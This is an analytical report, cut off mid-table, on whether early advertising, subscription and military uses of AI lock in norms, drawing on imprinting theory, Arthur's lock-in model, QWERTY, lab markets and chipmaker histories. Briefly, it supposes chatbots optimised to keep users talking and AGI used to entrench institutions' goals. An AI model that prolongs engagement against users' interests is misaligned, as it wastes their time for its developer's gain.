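# Do the first commercial and military uses of AI fix the norms of later systems?

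## The question and what would count as an answer

The first profitable use of a technology is the first application that brings its makers substantial income, whether from consumers, firms, advertisers or the state. It often arrives before anyone knows what else the technology will be good for. While it lasts, it influences whom the makers hire, what data they collect and what they optimise for. Economists, sociologists and historians of technology have long asked how much of that influence survives once other customers matter more.

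This question is now a practical one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Early income comes from subscriptions, coding tools, advertising and defence contracts. OpenAI sells advertising in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the US Department of Defense has contracts with several developers. Suppose advertising funds chatbots for five years and then stops being an important source of income. Would a much stronger system, built for hospitals in year ten, still tend to keep people talking? Or suppose a developer adapts a model for an army so that it answers questions the civilian version refuses. Would later civilian models refuse fewer questions?

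### What could become fixed, and where

In this report, a norm is a settled way of working or deciding. Some norms are organisational practices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. If a company uses such a document to decide whether to sell a model, that is an organisational practice.

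Other norms are part of the data pipeline, which is how an organisation gathers, labels and reuses data to build its systems. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appear to train their models on users' chats by default. Most, but not all, let users opt out.

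A norm can also be an objective that a system is built to meet. A developer might reward a chatbot for answers that people rate as helpful, or for engagement, measured by activity such as clicks, time spent and return visits. These objectives overlap a good deal, but a complete answer that ends the conversation scores well on helpfulness and badly on engagement.

How an objective gets into a model depends on how developers build the model. They first collect and filter an enormous amount of text. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of that text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has no settled way of responding to a user.

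Post-training shapes how a model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs and strengthens whatever produced the high scores. The scores can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Developers also teach models to refuse requests mainly during post-training. After release, they gather feedback from users and fine-tune again, usually without repeating the pre-training, so changes accumulate on the existing weights. Developers also use distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions cases that needed only 1,000 examples. Distillation could in principle pass a habit from one model to another without anyone having chosen it.

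A norm could become fixed in the firm, in the industry's standards, in the data and infrastructure, or in the trained model. These cases differ in who could undo the norm and how hard it would be to do so.

In *Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) acknowledge that somebody inside a firm has the authority to end a practice, but add that managers often fail to do so because people have fitted their routines to one another. One of their examples is Polaroid, which struggled to build a new competence in product development when it changed its research priorities.

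No single firm can undo an industry standard. Jedlička (2026) recalls in *Why do we need social singularity?* that it took an Act of Parliament in 1846 to settle the "gauge war" between Britain's railway companies over the width of their tracks. The most likely counterparts in AI are tool interfaces, agent frameworks and benchmarks. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), a paper on AI and software production, describes how these reinforce one another, along with training data and engineers' skills. According to the same paper, there is room for other designs wherever standards have not yet consolidated.

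Data and infrastructure can outlive the product that paid for them. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, attributes much of the inertia to long-lived, expensive assets. A firm can always pay to collect new data. Until it does, it has to rely on the old data, and it cannot learn from five years of chats with users of a free, advertising-funded product how nurses would have used the same tool.

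The trained model is the least familiar of the four. Jedlička uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models, and suggests that choices of training data and post-training may pass to successor systems. That is possible, but the evidence offered is mostly that models from different regions behave differently, for instance that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests. China's content rules are still in force, so developers there have a reason to make each new model refuse, whatever earlier models did. Cost gives Jedlička's suggestion some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a strong reason to build on existing systems.

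### Imprinting, path dependence and lock-in

Two theories explain how an early influence might last, and they predict different things.

Imprinting means taking on features of the surroundings during a short receptive period and keeping them after the surroundings change. The word comes from the study of young birds, which attach themselves to the first moving thing they see. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe applied the idea to organisations in 1965. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik, in *Imprinting* (2013), set three conditions for it: the organisation must have a sensitive period, when it is briefly and unusually open to outside influence; it must come to reflect features of its environment during that period; and those features must persist even if the environment later changes considerably.

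The last condition is the hardest to meet. If advertisers still provide most of a chatbot's revenue, a practice that suits them is ordinary adaptation to current incentives, and the first uses of AI aren't needed to explain it.

Founding is the most obvious period when an organisation is open to lasting influence, but Marquis and Tilcsik argue that such periods can recur. A major transition can make an organisation open to influence again and add a new imprint over the old ones. An AI developer might go through several of these transitions, such as when a research laboratory first sells a product or takes on its first military customer. This complicates any claim about "first" uses, because a later source of income could have more influence if it arrives while the firm is reorganising.

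Path dependence is a process in which early events, even small ones, affect which outcome occurs later. Increasing returns drive it, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this mechanism formally. Sydow and colleagues divide the process into three phases. At the start, many choices are open and nobody can tell which of them will matter. Then one choice begins to reinforce itself, because people get better at a routine by repeating it and because it works more smoothly as more colleagues follow it. The process may end in lock-in, a state in which no single actor is willing to bear the burden of leaving the present arrangement, even if another would be better. Lock-in can be nearly total for a technology sold on a market. In organisations, Sydow and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree and compare it to a corridor: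 people can vary how they carry out the pattern, but only within limits.

Under imprinting theory, an observer could have known the pattern at the outset because it is present from the beginning, whereas a path takes shape only over time. Imprinting theory also applies more widely, to organisations in general, while Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, consider path dependence the exception, occurring only where self-reinforcement takes over.

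Suppose a chatbot is funded by advertising. If imprinting shaped it, we would expect to find a practice the advertisers wanted still in place years later, such as judging product teams by return visits. Path dependence might instead leave a feature no advertiser asked for. Free access brings users, their chats improve the model, and the better model brings more users, until the firm cannot easily build a system without a constant supply of users' conversations.

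A firm can be locked into a practice that stays useful for years. Sydow and colleagues use the term "rationality shift" for the moment when circumstances change and the practice becomes harmful. Before then, an outsider can hardly tell whether the firm is able to abandon the practice, because the firm has had no reason to try.

### A test in four parts

To show that an early use fixed a norm, a case has to answer four questions.

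1. Did the use come early, at founding or during another sensitive period?
2. Does the practice reflect that use?
3. Did the practice outlast the use's share of income?
4. Did attempts to change the practice fail, or prove costly?

The second question needs a baseline. In *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, a framework for studying political turning points, Collier and Collier (1991) examine earlier conditions to avoid crediting a turning point with something that already existed. Internet companies were collecting data on their users long before any of them sold a chatbot, so a developer may have wanted to collect chats before it had any customers.

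The third question takes time to answer, and ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, describe a dispute over the market reforms that Latin American countries carried out in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2017, two decades or more after the reforms, some political scientists still thought it was too early to say whether the reforms had left a lasting legacy.

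A norm does not have to last forever to count as fixed, so calling it fixed is a claim about how long and how firmly it holds. Collier and Collier assume that every legacy eventually ends, and Collier and Munck cite the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's argument that even if a pattern is very likely to survive each step, its odds of surviving many steps fall quickly. For example, a practice with a 90 per cent chance of carrying over from one generation of models to the next has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting through ten generations (0.9 to the tenth power).

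In the fourth question, "costly" could refer to a one-off cost or a recurring one, and only a one-off cost is evidence of lock-in. Changing a practice may cost money once, for retraining staff or collecting new data. It may also cost money every year because the old practice earns more.

### How the same facts fit two explanations

Yearly costs are the main rival to any historical explanation because they act as a continuing incentive, a present reward that would sustain a practice whatever its past. Stinchcombe called this a "constant cause", and Collier and Munck illustrate it with strikes. Workers in Latin America's isolated mines and oilfields often went on strike. A country's long record of strikes might be a legacy of how the state first dealt with its unions, or the strikes might have continued simply because the mines were still there.

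King and colleagues explain training on users' chats in this second way. They say developers have already scraped as much English text from the web as they can and want more. Both old and new firms have that incentive today, so the practice alone is not evidence of lock-in.

A hypothetical firm, Tern, launches a free chatbot. In its first three years, advertisers supply 80 per cent of its income, and Tern judges its product teams by how many users return each day. By year eight, advertisers supply 5 per cent and companies that buy subscriptions for their staff supply the rest, but Tern still judges its teams the same way.

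On one reading, Tern is stuck with daily returns as its measure of success. Its managers were promoted for improving that number, and its post-training data consist of chats that brought people back. When an executive tried to switch to a measure of finished tasks in year six, the teams could no longer compare new versions with old ones and quietly went back to the old measure. On the other reading, Tern keeps the measure because it makes money. Companies renew subscriptions that their staff use every day, so daily returns predict renewals, and a newcomer that had never sold an advertisement would pick the same measure.

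Simple algebra separates the two. Suppose the old measure earns Tern *a* dollars a year and the new one *b*, switching has a one-time cost of *c*, and Tern plans *T* years ahead. Tern keeps the old measure whenever *T*(*b* − *a*) is less than *c*. If *a* is $100 million, *b* is $110 million, *c* is $60 million and *T* is five years, switching gains $50 million and costs $60 million, so Tern is locked in to the worse measure. If instead *a* is $110 million and *b* is $100 million, Tern keeps the old measure even if switching is free, so its history doesn't explain the choice. An outsider sees the same behaviour in both cases and rarely knows *a*, *b* or *c*. The most useful evidence is the choice of a newcomer, which has no switching cost and would choose the new measure in the first case and the old one in the second.

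Selection is the other confound, and it is harder to notice because some of the firms that would reveal it no longer exist. Suppose ten firms began as Tern did, each with its own early measure of success. Four find that their measure also suits corporate customers, so they keep it and prosper. The other six have measures that suit those customers badly. Three of them change their measure and are bought by larger companies, and three cannot bring themselves to change and go bankrupt. A researcher who arrives in year eight finds four independent firms, all using their original measure, and concludes that firms never abandon their early practices. In fact, only seven of the ten kept their measure. Four of those seven kept it because it was profitable, so the only real cases of lock-in are the three bankrupt firms, which are missing from the sample. To avoid this error, a researcher needs a list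 of firms drawn up at the start that still includes those later bought or bankrupted.

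## Models of lock-in and laboratory tests of them

If Tern was stuck, its own staff and data were the cause. A market of independent buyers can also get stuck, and W. Brian Arthur developed the standard model of how this happens. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur concluded that an economy can end up on a technological path that is not necessarily efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies will not easily shift it.

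### Arthur's model

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must pick A or B and keep it. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. This can happen because a technology improves with use. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once the designs had spent time in the air. The added value can also come from the other users. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects to use the same one.

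Suppose each buyer values their favourite at 10 and the other technology at 8, and every earlier adopter adds 0.1.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| A-leaning buyer | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |
| B-leaning buyer | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |

At first everyone buys their favourite. A's lead over B rises by one when an A-leaning buyer arrives and falls by one when a B-leaning buyer does. A lead of 20 is worth 2, which cancels a B-leaning buyer's preference, but the model assumes that indifferent buyers stay with their favourite. At a lead of 21, B-leaning buyers get more from A, so from then on everyone buys A, each purchase adds to the lead, and the market is locked in. B wins in the same way if it gets 21 ahead.

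Until then, the lead behaves like the winnings of a gambler who bets a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. The gambler takes an average of 21 × 21 = 441 tosses to get $21 ahead or behind, so the market takes an average of 441 adoptions to lock in. A and B are equally likely to win.

Suppose an early buyer, perhaps an army, takes 10 units of A before anyone else arrives. Because the game is fair, A's average final lead must equal its starting lead of 10. If A wins with probability *p*, then 21*p* − 21(1 − *p*) = 10, so *p* is 31/42, and the early order has raised A's chance of winning from 50 to about 74 per cent.

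That result depends on later buyers being evenly split. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note, gives the formula for uneven splits. If 55 per cent of later buyers lean towards B, A's chance of winning is about 1.5 per cent without the early order and about 11 per cent with it. An early buyer can easily tip a close contest, but even a small majority among later buyers usually outweighs a head start of this size.

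Random arrival is also a poor fit for first profitable uses, because the first customers tend to arrive together and want similar things. Arthur thought the most common real case was a technology that suited the conditions of its time and stayed in use after they changed. He suggested modelling it as a run of one type of buyer followed by an endless run of the other. In the example, if 20 A-leaning buyers come first and only B-leaning buyers follow, all the later buyers choose B and the early customers have no lasting effect. One more A-leaning buyer at the start is enough to make all the later buyers choose A.

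Lock-in of this kind need not make anyone worse off. After 21 early purchases of A, the 101st B-leaning buyer gets 8 + 0.1 × 121 = 20.1 from A. If all the B-leaning buyers had chosen B, the same person would have got 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20. If B gained 0.2 from each adopter rather than 0.1, the B-leaning buyers would still choose A, because B has no adopters yet, but the 101st would get 20.1 instead of 30. The harm comes from missing B's faster improvement, which is hard to know about in advance because it only shows up in use.

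The longer a market stays locked in, the more the loser has to improve to win buyers back. When A leads by 21, B must improve by slightly more than 0.1 to win back the buyers who originally preferred it. Once A leads by 100, its lead is worth 10, and B must improve by more than 8 to win back those buyers and by more than 12 to win over the rest.

Winning back B-leaning buyers may not be enough to revive B. If B improves by 8.05 when A leads by 100, B-leaning buyers return to B while A-leaning buyers stay with A. One more purchase of A would then restore the lock-in, while A-leaning buyers switch only if B cuts the lead to 60. B has a 1 in 41 chance of reaching that point first. This is why Arthur described subsidies in such markets as a "razor-edge", with small ones failing to revive the excluded technology and large ones driving out the dominant one.

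All of this assumes that adoption keeps adding value. If the bonus stopped growing after 15 adopters, it would never exceed 1.5, which is less than the difference in taste, and A and B would share the market indefinitely. Arthur allowed for this possibility. Whether a market locks in therefore depends on whether the bonus from adoption can grow larger than the difference in customers' tastes.

### The typewriter keyboard and its critics

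The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur, the inventor Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that the typing bars of his typewriter jammed, so he rearranged the letters so that in most words the bars came up from different directions. The Remington sewing-machine factory made about 1,000 of the typewriters. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers copied it.

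The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard a famous example of lock-in with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, and offices kept buying it because most typists knew it. David cited US Navy experiments from the Second World War in which typists retrained on the Dvorak layout, a rival designed in the 1930s, reportedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. If those results are right, offices have wasted effort for decades by keeping QWERTY.

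Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy experiments had poor controls and that August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his layout, was probably involved in them. They put more trust in a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, in which ten typists who took extra training on QWERTY improved more than ten who retrained on Dvorak.

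Their economic argument is harder to answer than their doubts about the Navy. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, almost any employer with many typists would gain from it, whatever other offices did. The faster retraining is said to pay for itself, the less plausible it is that the cost of switching kept everyone on QWERTY. An employer might worry that retrained typists would leave, but few would do so before the retraining had paid for itself.

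The story spread well beyond economics anyway. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) mentions a *Harvard Law Review* article that used the keyboard to argue that luck decides who wins and loses. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* that the layout was part of a deliberate and highly efficient strategy, and that its survival may have explanations other than path dependence. The keyboard is now weak evidence that markets settle on inferior technologies.

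Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out, in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), that people use "path dependence" for three different situations. In first-degree path dependence, the starting point affects the outcome but nobody loses by it. The direction of clock hands is a good example, since either direction tells the time equally well. Arthur mentions a clock from 1433 in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise, a design that disappeared after about 1550.

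In second-degree path dependence, people choose sensibly given what they know, but later learn that another choice would have been better, when switching is no longer worth the expense. Arthur's example of the narrow gauge of British railways may belong here, since engineers originally chose it for sound reasons.

In third-degree path dependence, people fail to bring about a better outcome that was feasible and that they could have known about. Only this degree implies an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis thought convincing examples were very rare. They argued that when people know how to fix an inefficiency, someone has a chance to make money by fixing it.

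Whether Tern should switch depends on its planning horizon. Switching would cost $60 million and earn an extra $10 million a year, which is $50 million over five years but $70 million over seven. If Tern doesn't switch only because its managers expect to leave within five years, the firm is making an avoidable error. The argument from profit also covers only losses that fall on someone who can pay to remove them. If a chatbot designed to bring users back wastes their time, the developer may have no reason to change it, even though a better arrangement is available.

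Jean-Philippe Vergne and Rodolphe Durand argued in *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence* (2010) that no case history can establish path dependence. A historian would have to show that the early events were accidental, that the process then reinforced itself, and that a different accident would have produced a different outcome. Nobody can observe what would have happened after a different accident.

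Arthur's account of the car illustrates why a single history cannot show how much of an outcome was luck. He wrote that petrol gained its decisive edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam designs of the day. Steam might have won if those designs had come three years later, or petrol engines might have suited cars better and overtaken steam anyway. The historical record fits both accounts. For this reason, Vergne and Durand recommended simulations, experiments and explicit counterfactual analysis. This is too strict as a rule for all historical work, since records can still show that a firm tried to change course and failed.

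### Markets in the laboratory

An experimenter can run the same market many times. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan did this with two competing platforms, one of them better by design. According to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong, 80 participants played in groups of four, and each game lasted 15 rounds. Only one platform, usually the inferior one, was open for the first third of the game. Then the other opened, and players could choose between the two in every round.

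Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes the economists Hossain and Morgan, who report that the inferior platform won none of their sixty laboratory markets. When the better platform arrived late and charged a higher fee, it took longer to catch on but still had 90 per cent of the market after four rounds. They concluded that the danger of lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace".

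That conclusion did not hold up well. Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment in *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014), using the original software and 48 Norwegian students, and got nearly the same results. They then changed one number in the payoff table and ran the experiment with 60 other students.

The four players can be thought of as two buyers and two sellers. In one version of the game, each player earns 9 points a round if all four meet on the better platform and 7 if all four meet on the worse one. Heggedal and Helland raised the payoff for a seller who has both buyers to himself on the worse platform from 8 points to 19. In theory this should make no difference, because the other seller, alone on the better platform, would earn more by joining them, so the situation cannot last.

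In practice, the better platform's share across all the markets in the last set of games averaged 97 per cent with the original payoffs and 36 per cent with the tempting payoff. Players tended to repeat choices that had recently earned them a lot of points, and the occasional 19 points kept drawing them to the worse platform.

A head start also mattered. When the inferior platform opened first, players were 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one in the altered game and about 9 points less likely in the original, though the second figure is less certain. But the altered markets did not lock in to the inferior platform either. In the last set of games, players in the altered game changed platform between rounds 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent in the original. Heggedal and Helland say that these failures are not QWERTY outcomes.

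In both experiments, a player who moved first and found nobody on the new platform lost a few points and could go back in the next round, whereas Arthur's buyers keep what they buy. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin, 2016) tested a game in which moves were final. Players followed others much as theory predicts, but they were more reluctant than expected to go first. A better technology that arrives late could fail simply because customers are reluctant to go first, even if most would gladly follow someone else.

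An experiment with songs gave a different result. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with zero downloads, so any difference between the worlds beyond sampling variation had to come from people following one another.

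Popular songs became more popular in all eight worlds than they were among people choosing independently, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Quality, measured by a song's popularity among the independent listeners, still had some effect. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

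Early luck affected which songs succeeded, but the better platform won in the original platform experiment. Arthur's theory might lead us to expect the opposite, because the platforms had true increasing returns, with each player earning more when the right people joined, whereas a song sounds the same however many strangers have downloaded it.

The difference lies mostly in what people knew and whether they could choose again. Hossain and Morgan's players could see the payoffs, so they knew which platform was better and only had to coordinate with three other people. They could also correct a bad choice in the next round. The listeners faced 48 unfamiliar songs and used other people's downloads as a guide. Each took part only once, so an early download stayed in the count even if later visitors disliked the song.

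Early luck may also fade if a market runs longer. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, worked out that following others keeps an inferior option on top only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose only 15 per cent of people would choose an option on their own, but 95 per cent of the first choosers happened to pick it. If later people weigh their own taste and its popularity equally, 55 per cent of the next group choose it. That is well below 95 per cent, so the option's share falls and keeps falling.

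Van de Rijt examined data from six earlier studies, including the song experiments, and found that the better options were gaining popularity in all six. In a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, the better option became the most popular in every trial. Arthur's locked-in market behaves differently because popularity changes what a buyer gets. Once A leads by 21, every new buyer chooses it, which easily meets van de Rijt's condition.

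The experiments suggest that popularity alone seldom keeps an inferior product in the lead for long when people can see an alternative and choose again. An early advantage is more likely to keep an inferior product in the lead where quality is hard to judge, where switching is expensive, or where popularity also makes a product more useful or easier to find. A person with a monthly chatbot subscription can switch fairly easily, but a hospital that has connected a model to its patient records is closer to Arthur's buyer, who chooses once.

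### Whether AI strengthens lock-in

Some writers expect AI to make lock-in far stronger than in any of these markets. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people, could keep an institution's goals stable for millions of years. The goals of human institutions drift because members die, successors have other priorities, and instructions lose their meaning. With AGI, an institution could store its original goals without errors, make exact copies of its decision-makers, and consult them whenever the goals were unclear. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, they thought little would bring it down.

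William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds other ways that decisions made this century could last. For example, people might extend their lives indefinitely and stay in power, or choose the values of the beings that come after them.

Exact copying helps a practice persist. If it raised a practice's chance of surviving each generation of models from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance of lasting ten generations would rise from about 35 to about 90 per cent. But copying only prevents accidental loss, and a company can still choose to drop a practice.

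These arguments also concern powerful people who want to preserve something and have the means to enforce it. A chatbot developer that optimised for engagement because advertisers paid for it has no commitment to preserving that practice, and it has competitors. Finnveden, Riedel, Shulman and MacAskill give good reasons to worry about a government or company that deliberately entrenches its values, but much less reason to expect that early commercial habits will become permanent by accident.

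Jedlička's "foundational imprints" are closer to the ordinary commercial case, but the paper also contains arguments against permanent, worldwide lock-in. Jedlička criticises scenarios of gradual human disempowerment for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what a technology does to them, and they organise, strike and pass laws, which the buyers in Arthur's model do not do. Jedlička also thinks full global standardisation is unlikely because the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI so differently. An early norm could therefore persist in one region and disappear in another.

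The most common reply to these worries is that developers replace their models within months, so a habit in one model hardly matters if nobody will be using that model a year later. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo that November and GPT-4o the following May.

In Arthur's model, lock-in can continue even when people replace what they bought. Suppose a purchase adds to a technology's value only until 100 more purchases follow it, because by then its owner has replaced it. If the last 100 buyers all chose A, B has no current users, and the next buyer still chooses A. The lock-in continues because people replace their purchases at different times, so each of them faces a market full of A.

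Replacement keeps the lock-in from getting worse. A's lead stays at 100, and B-leaning buyers will return once B improves by a little more than 8. If purchases counted forever, A's lead would reach 1,100 after another 1,000 buyers, and B would have to improve by more than 108. The market starts over only if everyone replaces at once and nothing carries over. So the reply is right about anything that exists only in a particular model, unless training passes habits on to its successors, which is an experimental question. The reply is much weaker for whatever surrounds the model.

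*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* describes how AI agents write software from specifications, tests, logs and written engineering guidelines, many of which earlier agents produced. A company can change its AI model in an afternoon and keep all of that material, including a guideline that made sense only for its first customer. Developers could rewrite the guideline with little effort, but only once they noticed it.

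Users' habits can outlast a model too. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's argument to people who hand work to AI without checking it. Skipping the check can make sense for each user, even as standards of evidence decline for everyone. Hila calls this "sociotechnical lock-in". The argument is theoretical, and Hila treats such states as stable only for a time. If a model makes enough errors, users lose trust and change their behavior.

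The clearest example of increasing returns in AI is in hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and software, rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the basic methods for training neural networks by the late 1980s, but the processors of the time ran them slowly. Graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed largely for video games, turned out to be very good at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. Within about a year, another team trained a network of similar size on a few machines with graphics processors.

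The success of neural networks then gave chipmakers a reason to specialise further in matrix multiplication. That made neural networks cheaper to run, and ideas that needed other kinds of calculation fell further behind. Hooker worries that a better approach may exist that nobody can test at scale, because no one will design an expensive chip for an unproven idea. Such an approach would be like technology B in Arthur's model, whose faster improvement would only show up in use.

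The first profitable use of a technology can have a large effect on a later one, as when people who bought video games paid for much of the hardware that made modern AI possible. Their money influenced which technical methods researchers could pursue. But the hardware does little to fix a norm about how AI should treat its users, because a chip that multiplies matrices quickly can run either a chatbot that tries to keep people talking or one that ends the conversation as soon as it has answered.

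The hardware case also shows a limit of using newcomers to detect lock-in. Like a newcomer to Tern's business, a new chipmaker has no switching costs, but nearly all AI software already depends on matrix multiplication. The chipmaker will probably build the same kind of chip as everyone else, even if a different kind would have been better had the field developed around it.

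## Long-running studies of young firms

A laboratory market lasts an hour or two and has no employees, so researchers have to compare real firms over many years to find out whether an early influence persists in an organisation. Most of those who have tried started from Stinchcombe's idea of imprinting.

In 1965, Stinchcombe observed that organisations founded in the same period tend to resemble one another long after the period ends. *Lasting History* (Wang and Xie, 2016), a Chinese review of research on imprinting, mentions his example of American college fraternities, which appeared in three periods with different economic and technical conditions. The fraternities from each period later developed in their own way.

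Wang and Xie also list Stinchcombe's reasons why an organisation might keep its original structure. It may still be the most efficient way to reach the organisation's goals. Tradition, vested interests and ideology may protect it. Or competition may be so weak that keeping the structure is easier than changing it. Efficiency is a continuing incentive, as when a new restaurant resembles one that opened in 1900 mostly because it still has to cook and serve food. Vested interests are closer to lock-in. Stinchcombe could not easily tell these two causes apart because he compared whole industries and types of organisation and did not follow individual firms through a change in their surroundings.

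### Chipmakers with different first customers

The management scholar Warren Boeker tested the idea on the American semiconductor industry, where the main customer changed within about a decade. According to Wang and Xie's account of his 1988 study, the defence establishment was the largest buyer of semiconductors in the 1950s and paid high prices to encourage experiments. Most firms founded in those years emphasized innovation. During the 1960s private customers became the main buyers, and suppliers began to compete fiercely on price. Firms founded after that put much less emphasis on research and concentrated on efficient production and strict cost control.

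Of the research on young firms, Boeker's comparison comes closest to the question of first profitable uses. The defence buyers came early, and the older firms' interest in research suited them. Like the newcomer in the Tern example, the later firms entered the same industry with no old habits to give up, and they chose to control costs. If the older firms kept favouring research in that market, their history was probably part of the reason.

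But a firm's early work can also shape its later choices by leaving it with useful assets. A chipmaker that had spent ten years on defence research owned laboratories and employed experienced scientists, so it may have profited more from further research than a newcomer would have. Its first customer would then have had a lasting effect on the firm without locking it into a worse choice.

Age is another difficulty, because the firms founded in the defence period are also the oldest in any given year. Wang and Xie cite Sørensen and Stuart (2000), who found that older firms innovated more efficiently than younger ones. A chipmaker founded in 1955 might look more innovative in 1980 than one founded in 1970 simply because it has had fifteen more years of practice. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare the two firms at the same age, for instance the first in 1965 and the second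 in 1980.

In a 1989 article, Boeker explained how such an imprint could form. Conditions at founding help the people in a firm agree on one strategy, and that agreement helps the strategy persist. Later conditions affect how long the firm keeps it. Boeker (1997), in *Strategic change*, found that firms changed strategy more when they were performing badly, when their chief executives and senior managers had served for a long time, and when the managers' lengths of service varied widely. The result for long service is surprising, since long-serving managers might be expected to defend the original strategy. The result for poor performance makes the effects of change harder to study, because firms that change strategy are often in trouble already.

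Customers were only one of the early influences on chipmakers. *The nature, sources, and consequences of firm differences in the early history* uses case studies to compare four chipmakers: Sprague Electric, Motorola, Shockley Semiconductor Laboratories and Fairchild Semiconductor. They performed very differently, mainly because they had different technical goals and were not equally good at connecting research with manufacturing. The case studies relate these differences to the firms' origins, which had lasting effects because the firms could not easily change. All four entered in the industry's early years, so a shared military customer cannot explain their different results.

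Robert Noyce had a large influence on Fairchild as its first head of research and then as its general manager during six years of rapid growth. According to the historian Leslie Berlin, his hands-off style helped create a culture that welcomed new ideas in research, manufacturing and marketing. Once Fairchild became a mass producer with several divisions, this style no longer worked and communication between the divisions broke down. This resembles the "rationality shift" that Sydow and colleagues describe, in which a practice serves a firm well until its circumstances change.

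*Organizational growth*, a later study of American semiconductor firms founded between 1978 and 1985, found that founding conditions can matter more as time passes. Of 102 firms, 98 took part and 92 had usable sales figures. Firms grew faster if their founding teams were larger, had worked together before and had more varied experience of the industry. The founding team made more difference than later chief executives did, and its effect increased over the years.

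An effect can increase over time even if the imprint does not get stronger. Suppose a better founding team gives one firm first-year sales of $11 million, against $10 million for a rival, and both then grow by 25 per cent a year. After five more years the gap has grown from $1 million to about $3 million, although the founding team has contributed nothing since the first year.

### Founders' blueprints in Silicon Valley

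The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies has the most detailed evidence on what happens when a young firm abandons its founders' ideas. In 1994, researchers began visiting technology firms in Silicon Valley that had at least ten employees and were mostly no more than ten years old. The chief executives of 186 firms agreed to take part. The researchers tracked the firms until June 2001, including those that went out of business or sold themselves to larger companies. Including these firms avoids most of the selection problem in the earlier example of ten firms, where the bankrupt ones had disappeared before the researcher arrived. The study still leaves out firms that failed before they had ten employees.

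The researchers asked each founder whether they had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" when starting the company, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. They coded the transcripts for what would keep employees at the firm, how the firm would choose them, and how it would coordinate their work. There were 36 possible combinations of answers, but many founders chose one of five.

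| Blueprint | Why people stay | How the firm chooses them | What coordinates their work | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task at hand | Colleagues and culture | 49 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Fit with the other staff | Colleagues and culture | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task at hand | Formal procedures | 8 |
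| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for the task at hand | The boss's direct oversight | 5 |

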